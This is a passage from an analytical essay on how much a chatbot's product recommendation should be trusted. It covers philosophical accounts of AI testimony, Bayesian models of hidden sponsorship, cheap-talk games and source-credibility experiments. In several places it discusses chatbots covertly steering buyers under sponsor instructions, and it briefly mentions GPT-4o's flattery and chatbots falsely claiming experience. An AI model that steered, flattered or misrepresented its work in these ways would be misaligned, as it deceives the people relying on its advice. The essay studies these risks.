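If the chatbot cannot assert, perhaps someone else asserts through it. Philip Nickel, whom Löhr quotes, wrote in 2013 that it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or assertion. He thought ultimate responsibility lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Green and Michel (2022) similarly hold that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. The idea works well for a shop whose staff have instructed its chatbot to recommend A. The shop recommends A, and the chatbot delivers the message much as a printed sign would.

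When nobody has chosen A, it works less well. Löhr imagines a future household assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon has to correct the order. But if the assistant says the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be out of place to blame Amazon, which neither controlled nor foresaw the remark and had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned. The owner has still been told something false and can find nobody who owes an apology. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". We must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots or conclude that they do not really speak, and Löhr prefers to extend it.

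The example may prove less than Löhr wants. People rarely resent a weather service for one wrong forecast, but the forecast is still the service's own. A company that knowingly sells an assistant that makes mistakes has also chosen to expose people to them. Löhr does distinguish responsibility for a defective product from what a speaker owes a particular hearer for a particular statement, and this matters to the vacuum cleaner buyer. A general chatbot's developer may owe the buyer a reasonably well-tested product, but no one at the company has a preference for A over B to defend if the buyer asks. Holding the chatbot itself responsible would not obviously help, because it has no way to make amends on its own account.

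### New concepts for machine speech

Some philosophers think the problem is that our existing categories of belief don't fit AI. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, considers two of these categories. Theories of instrument-based beliefs, such as those we form by reading a fuel gauge, usually cover whether the device and the reader's eyesight are reliable, but rarely cover the content of sentences. Theories of testimony-based beliefs do cover sentences, but they assume a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, for what people learn from machines that use language.

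Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines can testify. A testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something that people can trust rather than merely rely on. Freiman accepts that machines meet none of these conditions, but replies that even people do not always need to intend to testify. For example, Sylvia Plath did not directly intend anyone to read her diaries, but readers still learn from them. On this view, responsibility and trust belong to the people and institutions behind the machine, though Freiman leaves open how to divide them among so many people.

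Freiman then defines "AI-testimony" by three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. And it must seem to the hearer much like a person's testimony, which is a matter of degree. If a phone reads out a text message from Freiman's brother, the testimony is the brother's. A defibrillator's recorded instructions are not AI-testimony because no AI generated them. But a virtual assistant gives AI-testimony when it looks up and reports how many vaccine doses people have received. "My pick is A" would normally qualify too. It arguably would not if an operator's hidden instruction dictated A, because a human would then have been directly involved. The buyer, however, couldn't tell the difference.

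Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony adds only the requirement that the proposition be true. By this definition, a chatbot that chose between A and B at random and happened to choose correctly would give the buyer knowledge, which can't be right. Freiman would presumably add a reliability requirement from existing theories of knowledge. But then the buyer gains knowledge mostly because the chatbot is reliable, and its resemblance to a human speaker seems to contribute little, since the same advice in a bare table would be equally good evidence.

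Philosophers disagree about whether we need new terms for AI speech. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony but argues that "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both the view that chatbots speak for someone else and the view that their speech is a fiction. Drawing on how assertion develops, they argue that chatbot speech belongs to an intermediate category, "proto-assertion".

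Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that coining concepts does little to answer the questions people have, such as which of two AI systems to believe when they disagree. Bell suggests treating an AI as a testifier only as a model, in the way scientists use models. Bell relies on Mary Hesse's work on scientific analogy, which discusses the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. The comparison helps with motion and impact, but nobody concludes from it that molecules are brightly coloured. A buyer whose two chatbots recommend different vacuum cleaners could similarly treat them as human advisers, and ask which has the better record and who might benefit from the advice.

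This method is safe only if the buyer knows where the comparison fails. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may assume that it has used the machine, or that a confident tone means it has checked. Bell lists dissimilarities as well as similarities, but a buyer in a hurry probably won't. We may also need more than one model. John Greco describes four in an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), which treat the AI as an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extension of its user or part of a group agent. He suggests that different models may suit different technologies.

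### Chatbot output as fiction

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of texts its makers consider appropriate, rather than the world those texts describe. Ruyant compares it to a map of Lisbon, which represents Lisbon even when a tourist uses it in Brussels, because there are norms about what the map is for. A language model learned from text, its makers call it a model of language, and many of the units it processes are fragments of words that stand for nothing in the world. A conversation with a chatbot is therefore a kind of make-believe, in which "my pick is A" helps the buyer imagine what a helpful adviser might say. Fintan Mallory had also concluded in 2023 that chatbot conversations are fictions.

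On Ruyant's account, the fiction can become real when a person adopts it. If a shop assistant pastes the chatbot's answer into an email to a customer, the assistant has recommended A. Ruyant also thinks it would be more honest to present chatbots as fictional people than as "AI assistants". Patients offered advice from a fictional doctor might feel deluded, and Ruyant says they would be right, but an "AI doctor" deludes them just as much and makes the delusion harder to notice.

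The difficulty is that people do learn facts about vacuum cleaners from chatbots. Ruyant allows for this, since texts reflect the world and inferences about texts can lead to inferences about the world. But then it matters less that the model learned from text. Someone who had read every test report could give excellent advice about vacuum cleaners without ever having touched one. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, does not dispute Ruyant's conclusion but asks whether a new error can be detected and repaired. Suppose A's maker quietly fits a weaker motor. A model working only from its training would keep repeating the old suction figures, because at best it inherits the corrections people had made by the time it was trained. A chatbot that can retrieve a new test report could at least reflect the change in its answer.

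In an abstract for the UC Irvine conference, Ted Mark treats AI output as an indirect report of what some expert would say. A person may believe the output if an authority on the subject has asserted the claim somewhere, the model reports it reliably, and the person has good reason to think so. This account fits "A has the strongest suction in tests", provided that a tester wrote it. It fits less well when the chatbot is the first to judge that A suits this flat and this dog.

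### Claims of experience and claims of fact

If a chatbot believes nothing and favours nothing, its recommendations are neither sincere nor insincere, like the words on a price tag. Some people in the technology industry have called chatbots "bullshitters", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. Almotahari suspects that even this is too generous, because a bullshitter understands what truth is for and ignores it. The charge relies partly on the fact that language models first learn to produce plausible text. It is weaker against models that developers later train for correctness, as OpenAI says it does, although being trained for correctness isn't the same as caring about the truth.

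Some sentences are useful whether or not the speaker is sincere. "This vacuum cleaner has the strongest suction in tests" is true if the tests came out that way, whoever says it. But "I love using it" is true only if the speaker has used the vacuum cleaner and loves it. A chatbot has never used one, so the sentence cannot be true when a chatbot says it, even if chatbots have minds. Treating the company as the speaker does not help either, because the company could make the claim honestly only by finding an employee who loves the machine and quoting them.

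The claim also loses its value as evidence. A friend who says "I love using it" after months of use may have noticed things a laboratory test would miss, such as a cord that is too short or a dust container that spills. The chatbot has never used the machine. Its claim may reflect reviews by people who have, but then the honest wording is "many owners say they love it", and the buyer can look for those owners. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a language model that describes its own stage fright, which we can understand as playing the role of a certain kind of person. If the chatbot is playing a role in the same way when it says "I love using it", its enthusiasm is not evidence that the vacuum cleaner is good.

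Some sentences are harder to classify. "I compared the latest reviews" sounds like a claim of experience, but it can be roughly true if the system has just retrieved and processed those reviews. If it hasn't, the sentence is false and gives the buyer a bad reason for confidence. "A is easy to carry" sounds like a plain fact but depends on someone having carried it. The buyer can ignore the preference in "my pick is A" and keep the claim "A suits your flat better than B", which could be true even if no one has a preference.

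### Whether a trained model favours its answer

Training a model towards naming A does not by itself show that the model has no real preference for A. Human preferences also have outside causes. Many people favour the make of car their parents drove, and advertising has shaped many tastes that we regard as people's own. If an AI does not favour A, the reason must be something other than that training caused its tendency to name A.

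A model can favour product A in the sense that a loaded die favours six. Almotahari points out that we use psychological words loosely, as when we say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and that these words then do not explain behaviour in the same way as they do for people. A friend who favours A will probably say so however the buyer phrases the question, buy A for their own flat, and change their mind if it breaks. We could look for comparable patterns in a model's answers. The evidence so far is mixed, because models name the same brands repeatedly but ChatGPT's product lists change a good deal when someone repeats a question.

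An operator's hidden instruction complicates the question of whether an AI can be sincere. Suppose a model would recommend B under neutral instructions but recommends A because the shop has told it to. This resembles a salesperson who prefers B but recommends A for the commission, and we can describe the resemblance without deciding whether the model believes anything. No model answers entirely free of training and instructions, so we can't point to one answer as what it really thinks. But the buyer needs only a comparison of the model's picks with and without the shop's instruction.

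Whether an AI could be sincere in the full sense depends on whether it has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have minds and perform full speech acts, and Peter Graham examined their case at the UC Irvine conference. In another abstract for the conference, Yunlong Cao argues that experts can in principle check any program step by step, so the algorithm is always the best explanation of its output and we never need to mention beliefs. But the most detailed explanation is probably not always the best one, since a list of billions of calculations would not tell the buyer why the model recommended A. Tori Cotton attributes "belief-like informational states" to chatbots without consciousness. Bell presumes that current systems have no mental states, but would reconsider if the evidence changed. Millière (2026) traces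 such disputes to deep-seated disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better models alone are unlikely to settle them.

An AI system might also have something like beliefs about vacuum cleaners even if nothing were good or bad for it. It could then sincerely report what it believed, but Butlin and Viebahn would still deny that it asserted anything. A chatbot with interests might meet their sanctions requirement, but it might also have a motive to mislead.

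### What depends on calling it testimony

For philosophers who think we may believe speakers by default, it matters whether an AI's "my pick is A" is testimony. If it is only the output of an instrument, the buyer needs some reason to think the instrument reliable, though knowing that someone is responsible for checking it could be enough. The distinction matters at least as much on the assurance view, which requires someone to have given their word. It makes very little difference to reductionists, who ask for evidence of reliability either way.

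Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony". But Freiman reports that she also thinks a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking still has the same basis for believing what it says. The same could be true of someone who discovers that a vacuum cleaner recommendation came from a chatbot, if they believed it because the chatbot's earlier recommendations had been good. A buyer who believed the recommendation because it said "I love using it" loses that reason on learning that it came from a chatbot, whether or not we call the sentence testimony.

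## Formal models of how much a recommendation should change a belief

Whether or not "my pick is A" counts as testimony, probability theory offers a way to work out how far it should change the buyer's mind. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply with odds. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A buyer who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A suits the flat and the dog starts with odds of 3 to 7. On hearing the recommendation, the buyer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

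odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose the source recommends A with probability 0.8 if A suits the buyer and 0.2 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. The buyer should now think A is probably the right machine, but the chance that it isn't is still more than one in three.

The 0.8 and the 0.63 are easy to confuse. Biedermann, in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, calls this the "accuracy fallacy" and illustrates it with forensic comparisons. An examiner reports matching features with probability 0.9 when the features match and 0.05 when they don't. If the prior probability of a match was only about 0.11, a reported match has a 0.69 chance of being correct. Similarly, a buyer who gave A only a 0.05 chance beforehand, perhaps because the machine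 is obscure, should raise that to about 0.17 after the same recommendation from a chatbot.

### Hidden sponsors

Now suppose that A's maker secretly pays the operator, and that half the time the payment makes the source recommend A regardless of the facts. If A suits the buyer, the source recommends it with probability 0.9, because it recommends A in all of the cases decided by the payment and in 80% of the others. If A doesn't suit the buyer, the probability is 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the buyer's probability that A suits them should be about 0.39 after the recommendation.

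| Share of answers the sponsor fixes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A suits the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 1 | 0.30 |

Even a little sponsorship makes a recommendation much weaker evidence. When the sponsor decides one answer in ten, good recommendations of A rise only from 80 to 82 in a hundred, but bad ones rise from 20 to 28. When the sponsor decides every answer, the buyer's belief stays at its starting value of 0.3.

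The buyer usually won't know which row of the table applies. It is plausible that a sponsor fixes half of the answers, since Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Ask for a Table* that ten open models with a sponsorship cue in their instructions recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average. That figure isn't quite the same as the share of answers that a sponsor fixes.

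If the source recommends B despite the payment, A's maker did not determine that answer. The recommendation of B therefore keeps its full ratio of 4, however often A's maker interferes with other answers. This is why a shop assistant who recommends the cheaper machine is more convincing than one who recommends the expensive one. Buyers can make this inference only if they know or can guess who is paying.

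If buyers know how often a sponsor interferes, a small increase in interference can make them stop following the recommendation. A buyer who will purchase A only if it is at least 50% likely to be suitable will follow the recommendation when the sponsor fixes 20% of answers, but not when it fixes 21%. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies this kind of collapse. In its example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The bank reports as planned with some probability, and otherwise the leader secretly chooses what the report says. The firm starts out thinking the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and will invest heavily only if it thinks a good economy is at least 75% likely. If the bank is independent two-thirds of the time, a report designed to be completely accurate is just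 persuasive enough. If the bank is independent any less often, no report can persuade the firm to invest heavily.

The firm in this example is better off with the two-thirds independent bank than with a fully independent one. When the firm fully trusts the bank, the leader commissions a vague report that is just good enough to encourage investment, but when the firm is suspicious, the leader has to commission a more informative one. A chatbot company that buyers half trust might similarly gain by making its uninfluenced recommendations better. The result depends on the firm knowing how weak the bank is, and chatbot users rarely know how likely a recommendation is to have been influenced.

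### Gains, losses and the chance of detection

A recommender with nothing at stake has no motive to mislead, but it also faces no penalty for being wrong. Which of these matters more depends on who can influence the answer.

Suppose a shop earns an extra 5 dollars whenever its assistant steers a buyer to A when B would have been better. Steering is profitable if this gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. If one steered buyer in a hundred finds out, each detection must cost the shop more than 500 dollars to deter it, so refunding a 200-dollar vacuum cleaner would not be enough. Detection may well be this rare, because the buyer would have to learn both that B was better and that the shop knew it. If one buyer in ten found out, a loss of just over 50 dollars would be enough. Lost customers, bad publicity and legal liability can add to the loss.

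This calculation applies to the people who write the model's instructions, and a single instruction can steer many buyers. A shop that steered 100,000 of them would gain 500,000 dollars. Some of those buyers would almost certainly notice, but if one exposure ended the scheme, steering would be a bad bet only if that exposure cost the shop more than 500,000 dollars.

Penalties also encourage care. Suppose that checking a recommendation costs a dollar and lowers the chance of a mistake from 0.3 to 0.1. A recommender will check if each mistake costs them more than 5 dollars. One who pays nothing for mistakes has no financial reason to check, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. A friend may still check because they care about the buyer, and a developer may have built the check into the system, but this calculation doesn't include either possibility.

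### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the hearer cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and the hearer want somewhat different things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem was correct.

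Their best-known example can be adapted to a shop. The amount the buyer ought to spend is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0, for the cheapest machine, to 1, for the most expensive. The assistant has this information and the buyer doesn't. The buyer wants to spend exactly the right amount, while the shop wants the buyer to spend slightly more, by an amount b called the bias. For both of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance between what the buyer spends and what they want the buyer to spend.

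The assistant cannot name the exact right amount and be believed. If the buyer took the figure at face value, the shop would add b to it. If the buyer then subtracted b, the shop would add 2b, and so on. But the assistant can credibly give a vaguer message. With a bias of 0.05, it can tell the buyer that the right amount is low, medium or high, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The buyer then spends the midpoint of the range, about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

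The shop has no reason to cheat. If a buyer should spend exactly 0.13, the shop would like them to spend 0.18. That is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, the amounts buyers spend after hearing "low" and "medium", so the shop doesn't care which of the two the assistant says. The shop prefers "low" if the right amount is any less and "medium" if it is a little more. The same reasoning applies at the upper boundary. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, so "high" covers more than half the scale and is the least informative message.

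Since the ranges must fit between 0 and 1, the number of distinct messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the assistant's bias. For a bias of 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the limit is three. For a bias of 0.25, it is already 1 for two messages, so only one message is possible and the buyer learns nothing from it. These are upper limits, because it is also stable for the assistant to send messages at random and for the buyer to ignore them.

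Language models seem to reveal more in this game than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the assistant's role, with a stated bias and a rule for scoring the result. They measured how much of the hidden number the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, the theoretical limit was 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often ignored the required format. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. Instructing them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

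The exaggeration gained the models nothing because a buyer who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth, but a real buyer who doesn't know the shop's bias can't do this. The models could also be vaguer when prompted. After the researchers told them how many categories the theory allowed, the reasoning models gave a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages. So an operator might be able to get strategic vagueness from a model by asking for it, and a buyer can't count on the frankness the models showed without prompting.

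### Recommending one product over another

Another reason to believe a shop with two products is that praising A makes B look worse. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, analyses and tests a game in which an expert knows which of two products is good and the customer can buy either one or walk away. If the expert earns the same commission on each, an honest recommendation is in the expert's interest because it makes a sale more likely.

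Now suppose the commission is 15 dollars on A and 10 dollars on B, and the two products would be equally valuable if good. In equilibrium, the expert always recommends A when A is better and recommends it half the time when B is better. A recommendation of A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a customer who began at even odds should end up with a two-thirds probability that A is better. Customers reject a recommendation of A more often than one of B, which exactly offsets A's higher commission. The expert recommends B only when it is better, so customers can fully believe that recommendation. If the commission on A were twice that on B, the expert would recommend A every time and the customer would learn nothing. An expert who dislikes lying would falsely recommend A less often.

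When Chung and Harbaugh ran the game with people, experts recommended the higher-commission product more often, and customers were less likely to accept that recommendation. Advice worked less well when customers were unsure whether the expert was biased. Unbiased experts then tended to recommend the other product to avoid looking biased, and customers did not seem to allow for this enough. Training a neutral chatbot on whether people accept its advice could create the same pressure if its users suspect it of bias.

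Such training could also encourage what Chung and Harbaugh call pandering. When commissions are equal and the customer already favours A, the expert does better by recommending A even if B is the better product, because the customer is more likely to buy. This resembles GPT-4o's flattery, although the expert does it for money.

Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists four reasons, besides partly aligned interests, to listen to someone who is trying to persuade you. Someone with good news may find the message easier to send, just as the maker of a durable machine can more easily offer a long guarantee. The information may be verifiable, or the speaker may care about their reputation or have committed in advance to a policy for what to say. Links to test reports are an attempt to provide verifiable information, and a company's promise to keep advertisers out of its answers is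 an attempt at commitment.

### Credibility built over time

A speaker whose motives are unknown can earn trust by being right repeatedly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, shows that building such a reputation can benefit even someone who doesn't share the hearer's interests, and describes when that person gains by exploiting it. Suppose a shop expects to make 40 dollars from a customer's future purchases, and would lose all of it if the customer caught it steering them towards a more profitable product. The shop would not risk this for an extra 5 dollars on a toaster, but it might steer the customer towards an expensive kitchen for an extra 200 dollars, even if the customer were certain to find out. The customer's good experiences with toasters are therefore weak evidence about the shop's advice on kitchens.

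The same worry applies to a chatbot, although the model need not be planning anything. A company could give excellent recommendations for two years while attracting users, then add a sponsor's instruction to the system prompt. The buyer's experience would all come from before the change. A company that expected to keep its users for years would have more to lose from doing this than one about to close or sell the service.

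### Several recommendations at once

The strength of five recommendations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, depends on whether their sources are independent. If they are, the buyer multiplies the ratios to get 1,024, which would raise a probability of 0.3 to above 0.99. If four of the sources copied the fifth, the combined ratio is still 4, because the five recommendations contain only one verdict.

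Often the buyer can't tell whether the five sources are independent or copies. If there is an even chance that they are copies, the ratio is only about 5.6, much closer to 4 than to 1,024. Five independent sources would all recommend an unsuitable machine only about 3 times in 10,000, whereas five copies would do so 2 times in 10. If A is unsuitable, copying is therefore by far the most likely explanation for the agreement. Even a 1% chance that the sources are copies lowers the ratio from 1,024 to about 143. Sellers can also create copies by planting the same praise on several web pages.

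Asking one chatbot the same question five times is close to the copying case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models repeatedly estimate quantities that people can only guess at. When the same model answered the same question again, its errors had a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical mistakes every time. By the usual formula for combining correlated estimates, thirty such answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Using a different model each time helped somewhat, but thirty answers were still worth only about 1.65.

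The formula divides the number of answers, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It measures how much the errors average out, so it doesn't translate directly into a likelihood ratio. But if a chatbot's five answers are copies of one another with probability 0.9 and independent otherwise, the correlation is 0.9 and the likelihood ratio for five recommendations of A is about 4.2.

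ChatGPT's product lists change a lot from one request to the next, and repeating a question shows how unstable the answer is. A buyer who gets A only twice in five attempts has learned to be careful. But repetition can't remove an error that every answer shares, such as a preference for a famous brand. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, letting the models debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

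When models reason at length before answering, agreement between their answers may be even less informative about whether the answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing anything else. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so each answer was better evidence on its own, but a wrong answer was more likely to be repeated.

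Chatbots from different companies are not independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models agreed more often. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where AI judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time but were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, because their few mistakes tended to coincide.

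A buyer who asks only one model should still prefer one of these leading models to a weak one, because accuracy then matters more than independence. Adding the small models to a panel of leading ones gave more independent evidence, but the panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the best three alone. Hossain and colleagues also found that the pattern of shared errors matters, so the average correlation alone can't determine how much evidence five agreeing chatbots provide. None of these experiments was about shopping, where the models may share more or fewer sources.

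### Track records

A chatbot's good record could partly replace the stake that makes a friend's recommendation credible. Suppose someone has checked 50 of its recommendations and found 45 good. If we treat every level of accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the expected accuracy is (45 + 1) divided by (50 + 2), or about 0.88. The estimate is still quite uncertain, and the true figure is probably between about 0.8 and 0.95. For a buyer who has made only two purchases, both good, the same formula gives 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and most of that comes from the starting assumption.

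An accuracy of 0.88 does not by itself determine a likelihood ratio. If the choice is always between two machines and the chatbot is equally accurate whichever is better, the ratio is about 7.7, and the buyer's probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.77. But if A was the better machine in 45 of the 50 test cases and the chatbot recommended A every time, it would have the same record and its recommendation would be worthless as evidence. A useful test must therefore include enough cases in which A was not the better machine, and it should report the results for the two kinds of case separately.

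Records also apply only to cases like those tested. Biedermann discusses this as the "range of validation" of a method, and notes that deciding whether a new case falls within it takes judgement. Fifty recommendations for people with hard floors may be of little use to someone with a small flat and a long-haired dog. But if we required a perfect match, no record could ever help. A sensible compromise, which Biedermann describes as pragmatic, is to start from the general record and adjust it to the case. For a chatbot, the buyer would also need to know whether the company had changed the model or its instructions since the test.

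When a source has no track record, people might judge it by whether it agrees with what they already think. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare formal versions of this strategy. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either always right or completely random, and the hearer doesn't know which. If the buyer thinks the two are equally likely and that a random source would recommend A half the time, hearing "my pick is A" raises the probability that A suits the buyer from 0.3 to 0.56 and lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.5 to 0.375. The source seems less reliable because a reliable source would have been less likely than a random one to recommend A.

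This is reasonable for a single report but worrying for chatbots, because one that repeats the buyer's opinions gains trust without having been right about anything. Merdes and colleagues argue that neither this model nor Erik Olsson's more flexible one solves the basic problem of establishing a source's reliability from its reports alone. The Bovens–Hartmann model also treats a source as either always right or random, so if a chatbot recommends A, then B, then A, the buyer must ignore it. Olsson's model allows for sources that are right most of the time, and even for ones that are usually wrong, whose advice the buyer could benefit from reversing.

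### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured most of the figures the buyer needs. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the sponsor's share are all assumptions, so a ratio calculated from them is only as reliable as they are. It can be more useful to work backwards. A buyer who starts at 0.3 and wants at least even odds needs a ratio of about 2.3, and can then ask whether the source is plausibly that good without deciding whether the ratio is 3 or 5.

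The starting probability may also rest on some of the same evidence as the recommendation. If the buyer's 0.3 already reflects favourable reviews of A, and the chatbot drew on the same reviews, multiplying by 4 counts them twice. The ratio should measure what the recommendation adds to what this buyer already knows, so the same recommendation can justify a larger change in belief for someone who has read nothing than for someone who has read the reviews.

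The formal models also simplify the choice by mostly treating A as either suitable or not, although a vacuum cleaner can be quiet and still too heavy for the stairs. The games assume that speakers and hearers work out each other's strategies, but the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested did not behave that way, and the customers in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment did so imperfectly.

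## Experiments on which sources people find credible

Bayes' rule shows how much a recommendation should change the vacuum cleaner buyer's mind. Psychologists have been measuring how much messages actually change people's minds since around 1950, and marketing researchers later used their methods to study advertisements and then AI. The quality they measure most often is source credibility, or how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a source is. It can differ from the source's reliability because audiences usually judge by a name, a job title or a guess about motives.

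### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the classic experiment, which took place in a history class at Yale. Students read a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether television would close cinemas and whether an atomic submarine was yet feasible. Each article ended with the name of its author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, 93.7% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

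The main analysis covered 61 students, who read a total of 244 articles. When the students trusted the source, the share of readings that moved their opinion towards the article's position was 23.0 percentage points higher than the share that moved it away. When they distrusted the source, the difference was 6.6 points. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources was largest for the submarine article, at 36 points against zero. For the cinema article, the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive, perhaps because its author was a film gossip columnist, who might have known something about cinemas.

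Distrust affected whether the students accepted the argument, but they learned about the same number of facts from both kinds of source. They answered 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one.

Four weeks later the gap in opinion had closed, with net change down to about 12% for the trusted sources and up to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered much of the argument but no longer thought of its source when asked for their opinion. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. The finding has proved fragile. For at least two decades afterwards, reports of it relied mostly on the gap between the sources closing, and the rise for distrusted sources was too small on its own to rule out chance. If the effect extends to chatbots, a buyer who dismisses "A is the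 quieter machine" as chatbot talk might believe it a month later because he or she no longer connects the claim with the chatbot.

Hovland and Weiss also noted that they had no neutral source for comparison. Their experiment shows that the article persuaded more students when it was attributed to Oppenheimer than when it was attributed to *Pravda*, but not whether his name made it more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. Many comparisons of AI with human recommenders have the same limitation.

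### Inferring why a speaker spoke

Audiences also judge a speaker by asking why the speaker took a position. Harold Kelley's theory of attribution, as Wood (1978) explains in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, holds that a statement can have several causes. A speaker may say that A is better because of pressure from the situation, because of their own background, or because A is better. If the audience knows of a pressure that would explain the statement, it attributes the statement less to the facts, which Kelley called discounting. If the speaker makes the statement despite pressure against it, the audience attributes it more to the facts, which Kelley called augmentation.

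Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams provided an example of augmentation in 1966. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement proved very persuasive. Stronger enforcement would presumably hurt a criminal, so self-interest could not explain the argument.

Wood describes an experiment with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, also from 1978, that separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental protection. Some participants learned that the lawyer had previously sided with environmental groups, and others that the lawyer had sided with industry. The researchers also varied the audience, which was either company workers or a mixture of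 environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer's past made the speech predictable, participants thought the lawyer was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts. Wood calls this a knowledge bias. When the audience made the speech predictable, participants thought the lawyer was insincere and was saying what listeners wanted to hear. This is a reporting bias. In both cases the speech was less persuasive than when the lawyer defied expectations.

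The vacuum buyer could doubt a human recommender for either reason. A friend who has only owned A may have a knowledge bias, and a salesperson on commission may have a reporting bias.

### Expertise, payment and fame

Marketing researchers usually break credibility into parts. The textbook chapter *Celebrity Endorsement* defines expertise as a source's perceived ability to make valid assertions, and trustworthiness as its perceived willingness to make them. These closely match the two biases in the mayoral experiment. Roobina Ohanian's 1990 scale for rating celebrity endorsers measures both and adds attractiveness, which may help sell a product but isn't evidence of how well it works.

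Perceived expertise can also be a poor guide. *Consumers under the influence* (Kapitan and Silvera, 2011), a review of endorsement research, describes a study by St. James in which actors from a science fiction series were more effective endorsers of a digital cable recorder than a sitcom actor or a pop singer. Their roles gave them no knowledge of cable recorders, so audiences seem to have carried over their impression of the characters to the actors.

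Maria Cronley and colleagues found in 1999 that people tend to infer that a celebrity likes the endorsed product even when they know the celebrity was paid, which ought to make them discount the praise. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to treat people's words and actions as signs of what they are really like and to make too little allowance for their circumstances. In a doctoral dissertation on the same question, Kim found that people who do not enjoy effortful thinking much made this inference whether or not they were suspicious of the endorser's motives. The more people believed that the celebrity liked the product, the better they thought of the brand.

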